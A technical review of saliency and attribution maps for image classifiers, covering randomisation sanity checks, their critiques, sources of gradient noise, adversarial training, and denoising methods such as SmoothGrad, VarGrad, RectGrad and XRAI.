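Adebayo and colleagues used a model parameter randomisation test to find out which maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the logits and working back towards the pixels, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map is no use for finding faults in what the network learned.

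They measured similarity by rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and computed it both with and without the scores' signs. For Inception v3, they added two measures of visual similarity, including SSIM (structural similarity), which compares the two maps patch by patch.

In the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of them. Such a network has to memorise the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map stayed the same when the diagnoses were randomised, it could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis. They ran this test on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

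The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights became random. For a network trained to estimate age from bone X-rays, the guided-backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the one for the same network with random weights. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation changed, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

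With input-times-gradient and integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of the magnitudes stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the digit was also still clearly visible in the maps, but many of the signs had changed. Someone who looked only at the picture could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

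Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector and found that several resembled it. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that reacted least to randomisation, produced the most similar maps. In another comparison, they set everything in the image except the edges to zero and recomputed the maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

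They warn of confirmation bias, because an object's edges usually coincide with what a viewer already thinks is relevant. *Deep Transfer Learning for Automated Diagnosis of Skin Lesions from Photographs* (2020) shows how easily this can arise. It used integrated gradients with a black baseline, observed that the networks focused mainly on the edges of the lesions, and noted that this matched expectations because melanomas often have uneven or notched edges. But where a dark lesion borders on lighter skin, a black-baseline map would tend to show the border even if the derivatives were random, so the map can't establish that the networks used the edges, although they may well have.

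### How much of the map is the photograph?

To test the image's influence directly, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by two different sets of random numbers and compared the products. The products stayed similar even when the random numbers changed drastically, because the image dominated them.

They also worked through a linear model, w·x. Its gradient is w, which is white noise if the weights are random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each weight by its pixel, which gives a noisy copy of the photograph. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of ½. This must be a slip, since the scores would then add up to only half the output.)

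Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured this effect on MNIST in *A Note about*. They compared integrated-gradients maps from a trained network with maps from increasingly randomised versions of it, ignoring signs and leaving out black pixels. The rank correlation dropped sharply when the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digits by unrelated random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, so the input image alone can account for nearly all the remaining similarity.

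*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) gives the same explanation. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) does not depend on the weights, so randomising them cannot remove it from the map. This also applies to input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT.

Displaying the map can multiply the scores by the photograph a second time. In the original paper on integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues made their pictures by adding up each pixel's scores for the three colours and scaling the photograph's pixels by the result. With a black baseline, if one pixel is four times as bright as another and has the same average derivative, its score is four times as large and it appears sixteen times as bright.

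The multiplication is needed for completeness. But the factor is the same for every network, so an outline in the map is poor evidence that a particular network detects that outline.

Gupta and Arora (2019) changed the maps to pass the tests. They compute a map for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel's brightness multiplies its scores for all classes by the same factor, so it cannot determine which class wins.

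### Objections to the randomisation tests

Sundararajan and Taly were responding to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by most of the same researchers as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The workshop paper had reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. For integrated gradients on MNIST, Sundararajan and Taly traced this result to the use of magnitudes without signs and to the black background. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all those pixels score zero for every network. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if both are zero in the same half of their positions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. *Sanity Checks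 for Saliency Maps* then reported results both with and without signs.

The signs therefore depend on the network's weights, but this doesn't make them correct. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. They removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the sum of the signed scores in each set predicted the change in the logit. A perfect map would score 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.020 and the gradient map −0.004, each with an uncertainty of about 0.004. Integrated gradients is meant to measure contributions, unlike the gradient map, yet its signed scores barely predicted the effect of removing scattered pixels.

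Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorts the tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph often has one object in the middle. A correct map for the trained network should mark the digit or object, and a map for a random network may mark it too because nothing else is there. The two maps can then look alike even if the method responds to the weights.

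To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld paired small photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed this version of the test, as did the gradient map. They conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

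*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, that the test favours noisy maps. SSIM depends on how closely two maps vary together within each patch. If a map is pure noise, its values before and after randomisation are unrelated, so the similarity is close to zero, the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration supports this, with an average SSIM of 0.00027 between a gradient map and a random map. The gradient map may therefore have done well partly because it is noisy.

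Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake relevant, so a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant. When they randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were strongly correlated with the original ones because the shortcut carries information past that layer. A faithful map should therefore hardly change, but the test would give it a worse score for this.

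Guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the gradient map, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients on a test that replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Randomisation tests gave the reverse ranking. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network does, but they recommend using randomisation tests only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

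These objections weaken the ranking of methods more than the finding about the photograph. Lower layers that have not yet been randomised could explain why a bird remains visible after a few steps, but not why it stays visible in input-times-gradient maps throughout the randomisation, or why an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to these checks. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise in the map counts for less. This strongly raised the similarity scores of the gradient methods, which means they did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to explain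 only a small part of the gap. The second repair measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is randomized. No method was consistently the best on that test.

Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check and cites the kind of objection that Binder and colleagues raised to top-down randomisation. Sarpong and Commey treat both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

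### Is the noise worse at object boundaries?

There seems to be no published comparison of the noise along an object's boundary with the noise elsewhere in the map. The frequency and total-variation measurements of grain cover whole maps. Murphy and Shrestha used the outlines of objects, but only to measure the share of positive score inside them, which was 49% for the gradient map and 52% for integrated gradients on ResNet-50. A map with very ragged boundaries could still do well on this measure. The correlations of −0.45 and +0.56 concern the size of the gradient at edges of every kind, not how much it varies there.

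The closest measure is the Edge Alignment Score in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026). It averages the strength of the image's edges over all pixels, giving more weight to pixels where the map's values change sharply. A map scores high if its changes occur at strong edges and low if they are scattered over flat areas. Noise away from edges therefore lowers the score, but noise along them does not. The score also covers all edges in the image, not only object boundaries.

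Another problem with the score is that a map can score high by copying the photograph. In a one-dimensional version of the score, applied to the six-pixel example, the gradient and input-times-gradient both score 0.13, and integrated gradients with the mid-grey baseline scores 0.01. The row of pixels itself, used as a map without any network, scores 0.56.

Other descriptions of noisy or prominent edges are based on looking at the maps. For example, *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) compares integrated gradients and two of its variants with and without a correction intended to remove noise. Singhi and Kumari observed that the uncorrected maps highlight the image's edges and the corrected ones look more like patches, but they did not measure the difference.

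The claim that boundaries are especially noisy therefore rests on visual inspection and on the mechanism, which supports only part of it. The mechanism would produce broken outlines where faint texture lies next to an edge, but it would produce equally strong grain in any textured area of the same brightness. Viewers may notice grain more easily on an outline because they expect a continuous line there. A direct test would use photographs with hand-drawn object outlines and compare how much the map varies in a narrow band along each outline with how much it varies in areas of similar brightness and texture elsewhere.

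## Does the noise show what the model uses?

The noise in a gradient map may show that the network relies on cues scattered over the image, or it may arise because the derivatives change from pixel to pixel for reasons unrelated to the network's decision. *SmoothGrad* raised both possibilities in 2017 and left the question open. Later experiments support part of each view. The derivatives do describe how the network would respond to small changes in the image, but many of the pixels they highlight have little effect on the prediction.

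Some networks can rely on scattered pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows small sets of pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs that networks classify with at least 99% confidence. To test whether such pixels carry real information about the class, the study trained new classifiers on only 5% of each CIFAR-10 image (about 51 of its 1,024 pixels) and tested them on new images reduced in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that standard datasets contain many patterns that predict the class very well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A map of such patterns could look like noise and still accurately show what the model uses.

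However, this doesn't show that the bright dots in a gradient map are the pixels the network relies on. The sparse sets came from a search for pixels that keep the network's confidence high, and those pixels need not have large derivatives. Muzellec and colleagues also found that a gradient without its fine detail predicts the output almost as well as the full gradient. This counts against the view that the noise shows what the model uses, at least for broad changes to the image.

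### A patch that carries no information

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested the view that noisy maps truthfully show what the model uses. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values, which could not help with classification, and trained a convolutional network on these images. Its test accuracy hardly changed. If gradient maps marked only what matters for classification, they should have been blank on the patch, but the derivatives there were clearly not zero. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps can be untruthful, though they add that some of the noise may not come from irrelevant features.

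The result is weaker evidence against the gradient than it sounds. In the version of the experiment that compared attribution methods, every image had the same patch, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to changes in it. Suppose the logit is 2 times a pixel on the bird plus 5 times a pixel in the corner, and the corner pixel is 0.4 in every image. The corner adds 2 to every logit, which doesn't help distinguish the images. Its derivative is still correctly 5, because brightening the corner by 0.1 would raise the logit by 0.5.

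As with the flowers in front of the rooster, the map misleads only readers who treat it as a list of evidence. Methods that measure contribution can have the same problem. In the example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the corner a score of 0.4 × 5 = 2. With another training image as the baseline, the score is zero because both images have the same corner.

In a second experiment, on ordinary backgrounds, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and blanked out parts of the network's feature maps in random order, either on the object or on the background. They measured how far the correct class's logit was above the next highest. Blanking out the object reduced this gap more than blanking out the background. Yet when they looked at the feature maps, background features seemed to pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features.

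They therefore proposed that maps are noisy because the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If such a feature passes through the ReLUs, the backward pass sends a derivative to the pixels that produced it. In Inception V4, they observed that background derivatives could be fairly small in the late layers and grew as the backward pass approached the pixels.

The hypothesis explains why the background gets any score, but not why neighbouring background pixels get such different scores. ReLUs switching on and off and strides explain that better. Kim and colleagues also compared the feature maps only by eye and left the measurement to later work.

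### Rectified Gradient

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, filters out these features during the backward pass. At each ReLU, it multiplies the unit's output by the derivative arriving from above, and passes the derivative on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues illustrate the choice with four units that feed into a single sum. Here the threshold lets only the largest product through:

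| Unit | Output | Derivative | Product | Gradient map | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the RectGrad comparisons, the threshold was the 98th percentile of the products in each layer, so only about 2% of the units passed anything back. At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and sets negative scores to zero. With a threshold of zero, it is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative scores set to zero.

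RectGrad's maps were much cleaner. On CIFAR-10, they had the lowest total variation and put the least attribution on the background, even after Kim and colleagues removed the low scores from the other methods' maps to make them equally sparse. RectGrad and DeepLIFT both put very little attribution on the random patch.

Two retraining tests checked whether the surviving pixels mattered. ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with a constant, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. KAR (keep and retrain) replaces the lowest-scoring pixels instead and measures the loss of accuracy. A better attribution method gives lower accuracy in ROAR and a smaller loss in KAR.

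| Method | ROAR | KAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The gradient map did no better than random scores. RectGrad's lead was large on KAR but tiny on ROAR, where each point on the curve is an average over only three networks. Both tests also retrain the network, and the new network can learn to use whatever pixels are left. ROAR and KAR therefore show where the images carry information about the class, but the original network may have used different pixels.

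A clean RectGrad map doesn't prove that the noise it removed misrepresented the network, because RectGrad's rule would remove most of the derivatives from any network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) groups RectGrad with guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. According to its analysis, these methods give readable maps that hold up when parts of the image are covered but change little when the network's weights are randomised. Kim and colleagues had found that RectGrad's maps usually changed when a tiny change to the image altered the predicted class, so the maps do depend on the prediction to some degree. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) concludes that many methods that modify the backward pass don't explain the network's decision faithfully, for a reason that cannot apply to the unmodified gradient.

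### Features that matter in other images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST that helps clarify what the unexplained derivatives mean. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The order of the blocks is random.

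Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the whole square pattern to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks' decisions did not depend on it. The gradient maps still marked both the pattern and the digit.

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. These networks' gradient maps marked the digit and left the pattern below it mostly dark.

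Shah and colleagues also analysed a simpler case, which in its smallest form has ten input numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers. The derivative is then 1 for all five, although only one of them contains evidence. For a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer, they proved that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally strong in every position where evidence can occur and zero everywhere else. The networks they trained behaved the same way.

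The derivatives at the four empty positions are correct, since putting a +1 there would change the output. They show where the network would respond to evidence, even if the input has none there. Multiplying by the input would remove these positions from the map in this example, because they contain zeros. It would not remove the square pattern from a BlockMNIST map, because the pattern's pixels are not zero.

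The mismatch was worse on photographs. Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest derivatives, or only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest derivatives gave higher accuracy whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. This fits the negative correlation between gradient size and edge strength in ordinary networks, since edges help identify objects. But like ROAR, the test measures information in the images and doesn't directly measure what the original network used.

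### Noise about one network and noise about the data

People sometimes use a classifier to learn about the things it classifies. For example, a pathologist might train a network to predict how a tumour will develop, then use attribution maps to see which features of the tissue matter. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand asked whether the maps are reliable enough for this in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023).

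Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette that differed only in their random starting weights and other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. The copies were about equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same photograph differed considerably. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area marked in one network's map barely overlapped the area marked in the average map. The researchers chose example pictures that showed large differences, but they also measured the variation over the whole validation set.

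Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the overall strength of the average map by the overall spread of the individual maps around it. Below 1, the differences between networks are larger than what the networks have in common. The results for ResNet-18 on Imagenette were:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.589 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 |
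| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 |

Averaging the maps of n networks should raise the ratio by a factor of about √n, since random differences partly cancel. With 30 networks the factor is about 5.5, which would raise the gradient map's ratio from 0.589 to about 3.2. This requires training 30 networks instead of one.

Averaging gradient maps across networks can remove accurate information about each network. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright, so they carry the same information. One network computes 2 times the left pixel and another computes 2 times the right one, so both give the same output for every image in the dataset. Their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the average is (1, 1). Each original map is correct for its own network. Someone who wants to know which pixels carry information should use the average, but someone checking the first network for faults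 should use (2, 0), because that network ignores the right pixel.

Woerl and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider the starting weights extrinsic to the phenomenon, meaning that the weights affect the map but have nothing to do with tumours or golf balls. They stress that the variation doesn't make the individual maps wrong.

The ratio compares networks rather than neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't measure grain. If strides produce a checkerboard in the same positions in every copy, it could survive the averaging. Still, some of the same design choices seem to affect both grain and the ratio. In small networks, adding either ReLUs or max-pooling sharply lowered the ratio, more layers lowered it further, and wider layers raised it. But replacing the ReLUs in VGG19 with softplus did not change the overall pattern, so the ReLU's sharp corner is probably not the main reason maps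 differ between networks.

### Training the network to have a cleaner gradient

Adversarial training is another way to test whether the grain in the maps comes from the network itself. It makes networks robust to tiny misleading changes in an image. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, usually with a limit ε on the change in any one colour value, and the network learns from the altered images.

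Such attacks exploit the scattered sensitivity that a grainy map shows, so in this sense the grain is accurate. Suppose each of the 150,528 colour values has a derivative of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 1/255 in whichever direction lowers the logit would be invisible in the photograph, but it would reduce the logit by about 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9 if the derivatives stayed constant over this distance.

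The ten-number example suggests how training can remove the leakage. If the network adds up the first five numbers and the evidence is +1, an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can lower the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, from 1 to −0.75, and so change the predicted class. If the network ignores each number unless it is more than 0.5 away from zero, and counts only the excess, the attacker can reduce the evidence from 0.5 to 0.15 but cannot get any response at the four empty positions. The derivative at those positions is now zero, and the map marks only the real evidence. Shah and colleagues found this pattern in adversarially trained networks, but left how such training suppresses the leakage to future work. On BlockMNIST, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks did not highlight the square pattern, and these networks were as accurate as the ordinary ones, so the sensitivity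 they had lost was of no use for classifying these images.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why the remaining derivatives concentrate on few pixels. When an attacker can change every value by up to ε, the possible damage is about ε times the sum of the derivatives' magnitudes, so training favours networks with a small sum. Suppose one pixel differs by 2 between two classes, another differs by 1, and the network needs a difference of 2 in its output. Weights of 1 and 0 achieve this, as do weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The magnitudes add up to 1 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second, so the network does better using only the first pixel. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, the sum of the squared weights matters instead. This is 1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the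 second, which favours using both pixels.

Lunk and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the network's width grow and ε shrinks, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises a combination of the average sum of magnitudes and the network's complexity. Consistent with this, larger values of ε gave smaller sums and sparser gradients in experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Even a small ε that left accuracy about the same as in ordinary training had a clear effect. Limiting the squared changes did not make the gradients sparser.

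Other ways of making networks robust also clean up the maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that clearer maps are a general property of robust networks, though in non-linear networks the relationship holds only on average. *SmoothGrad* found that adding random noise to the training images sharpened the maps. Srinivas and Bordt suggest in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) that these networks are more robust to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that produce another realistic image. Their gradients then point mostly towards realistic changes, which people can recognise. Srinivas and Bordt also warn that excessive robustness affects both a network's accuracy and how well its gradients match human perception.

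In all these cases, only the training changed, while the method of computing the map stayed the same. Part of the noise in ordinary maps must therefore come from the network and not just from differentiation. But the BlockMNIST result shows that noise can come from the network without reflecting anything useful to it.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of training by comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block after the network's first block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 filter, mixes the blurred maps through learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. The results below are for gradient maps. All figures except accuracy are averages over 1,000 test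 images that all three networks classified correctly.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Instability | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
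| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. Instability is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the logits when the image changes slightly and the predicted class stays the same, so lower is better. The faithfulness test is a deletion test that fills the gaps with interpolated values plus some noise and measures the drop in performance, so higher is better.

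Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. Smoothing reduced the instability, but never below the level seen with ordinary training. By another measure, the similarity between the maps of an image and of a noisy copy, adversarial training improved stability and smoothing improved it further. On Imagenette, the most realistic of the three datasets, sparsity rose by only 0.02 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by 25.5 points without smoothing and 29.7 points with it.

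The Gini index also doesn't measure where the scores are. Shuffling them over the whole image would leave the index unchanged, so a map of a few scattered dots can be as sparse as a map of a clean outline. The faithfulness scores are also hard to compare because they come from different networks. A higher score could mean that the map is better or that the network is easier to disrupt.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The corresponding ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed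 version easiest to understand, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training.

These preferences concern how the maps look, and the students could not check the maps against the networks. The networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

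## How far can the noise in gradient maps be reduced?

Adversarial training makes gradient maps less noisy, but it produces a different network. Explaining an existing network leaves only the computation of the map to change. Rectified Gradient blocks most derivatives in the backward pass, and FORGrad filters out the gradient's fine detail. Other methods average derivatives over noisy copies of the image, add up scores over regions, or change the path that integrated gradients follows and the weight given to each step.

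### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad targets the derivatives that jump when a ReLU switches on or off. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

scoreᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

The values in each noise image εₖ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If a derivative is positive in some copies and negative in others, it largely cancels out.

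Let F_σ(x) be the network's average output over all noisy versions of x, which makes F_σ a smoothed version of the network. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so SmoothGrad with many noisy copies gives a correct gradient map for F_σ, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

The six-pixel row with brightness 0.20, 0.21, 0.20, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80 shows the effect. The network adds up the positive differences between neighbours, so a pixel's derivative is the state of the ReLU on its left (1 for on, 0 for off) minus the state of the ReLU on its right. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel gives each difference noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. In the flat areas the true differences are only 0.01 and −0.01, so those ReLUs are on in about 53% and 47% of the noisy copies. The ReLU at the edge is almost always on, because the difference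 there is 0.60, more than four standard deviations above zero. The average derivative is therefore about 0.06 for pixel 2 (0.53 − 0.47) and 0.53 for pixel 4 (1.00 − 0.47).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.53 | +0.06 | −0.53 | +0.53 | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Average magnitude | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
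| Variance (VarGrad) | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The edge at pixels 3 and 4 now stands out from pixels 2 and 5. The end pixels also keep 0.53, but only because each belongs to a single difference, so nothing cancels it.

These values are for infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the result at pixel 2 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.12, twice its expected size, and halving the standard deviation takes four times as many copies. *SmoothGrad* reports little visible change beyond 50 copies on Inception v3, and recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. These settings come from visual comparisons, as *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes. The best noise level also differed from image to image.

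SmoothGrad loses faint detail. Per unit of change, the original network responds as strongly to a difference of 0.01 as to one of 0.60, but the smoothed map doesn't show this. If two bird species differed only in a faint feather texture, the map could miss the texture the network uses to tell them apart.

It also matters whether the derivatives are averaged before or after their magnitudes are taken. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging the magnitudes, a common variant, does not give the gradient of any smoothed network. In the six-pixel row, this variant makes the flat areas brighter than the edge because derivatives with opposite signs no longer cancel.

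The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. In a random sample of 200 images, its maps looked more coherent than gradient and integrated-gradients maps, especially when the object had a uniform background. They also seemed to separate two objects in the same image better.

### Retraining tests and VarGrad

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) and applied it to SmoothGrad. The team trained five new ResNet-50 networks for each method and share of pixels removed, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. Been Kim, one of the paper's four authors, had also worked on SmoothGrad.

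Replacing 90% of pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images were unlike those the network had been trained on.

Averaging 15 noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help. It did worse than random scores, and for gradient maps and integrated gradients it also did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random on all three image collections. One of them, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares each derivative before averaging. The public SmoothGrad code does this by default, so many published "SmoothGrad" maps may be SmoothGrad-Squared maps.

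The other variant was VarGrad, from Adebayo and colleagues, which takes the variance of the derivatives over the noisy copies. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes this variance as the average of the squared derivatives minus the square of their average. For small noise and a smooth function, the derivative in a noisy copy is roughly the original derivative plus the second derivatives times the noise. The original derivative is the same in every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. VarGrad therefore measures how unstable the gradient is under noise, regardless of its value at the original image.

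In the six-pixel row, VarGrad is highest in the flat areas, where SmoothGrad is lowest. This makes it hard to see why VarGrad should find important pixels. Hooker and colleagues leave the question open, but they observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. A new network can infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing object, so ROAR probably favours concentrated maps. Squaring also ranks large negative derivatives first instead of last, but squaring a single map made it perform only slightly better than random.

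### Adding up scores over regions

*XRAI* adds up integrated-gradients scores over neighbouring pixels instead of averaging over copies of the image. It motivates this with a made-up function of two pixels that equals 1 when both have the value 127 and falls below 0.5 nearby. Both pixels are essential at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them a score of zero, though the sum of the two scores is always right. How the scores are split depends on random values of the function far from the peak.

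The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar colour, using six settings from fine to coarse, and widen each region by 5 pixels.
2. Compute integrated gradients with a black and a white baseline.
3. Select the region with the highest score per unit of area.
4. Repeat, counting only pixels that no selected region covers yet, until the regions fill the image.

The order of selection gives the ranking. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had a mix of positive and negative scores for "cat", but the scores summed to a positive number on the cat and a negative number on the dog.

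XRAI loses detail within regions. Completeness still holds if each region's score is the sum of the attributions of its newly covered pixels, but not if the regions are only ranked. The sharp outlines come from the colours of the photograph, so they are not evidence that the network used those outlines.

*XRAI* introduced the softmax information curve (SIC) to test maps. It is an insertion curve that starts from a blurred image and plots the probability of the original class, as a share of its original value, against the compressed file size of the partly restored image. A larger area under the curve is better. The curve uses file size instead of the number of pixels because a few scattered pixels can sketch a whole object. But scattered pixels also compress badly, so using file size favours connected regions.

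On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.575. XRAI, which uses the same two baselines but adds up the scores over regions, scored 0.749, close to the 0.760 of Grad-CAM, which is also coarse. Input-times-gradient scored 0.315, lower than the 0.445 for random scores.

### A path that avoids large derivatives

Integrated gradients adds its own noise along the path. At each step, the pixels' scores can be large even when they add up to almost no change in the output. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, compared the change in output with the size of the derivatives as a photograph brightened from black. After about 30% of the path, the output hardly changed, but the derivatives stayed large. The derivatives were also correlated from step to step, so the scores of irrelevant pixels built up instead of cancelling out.

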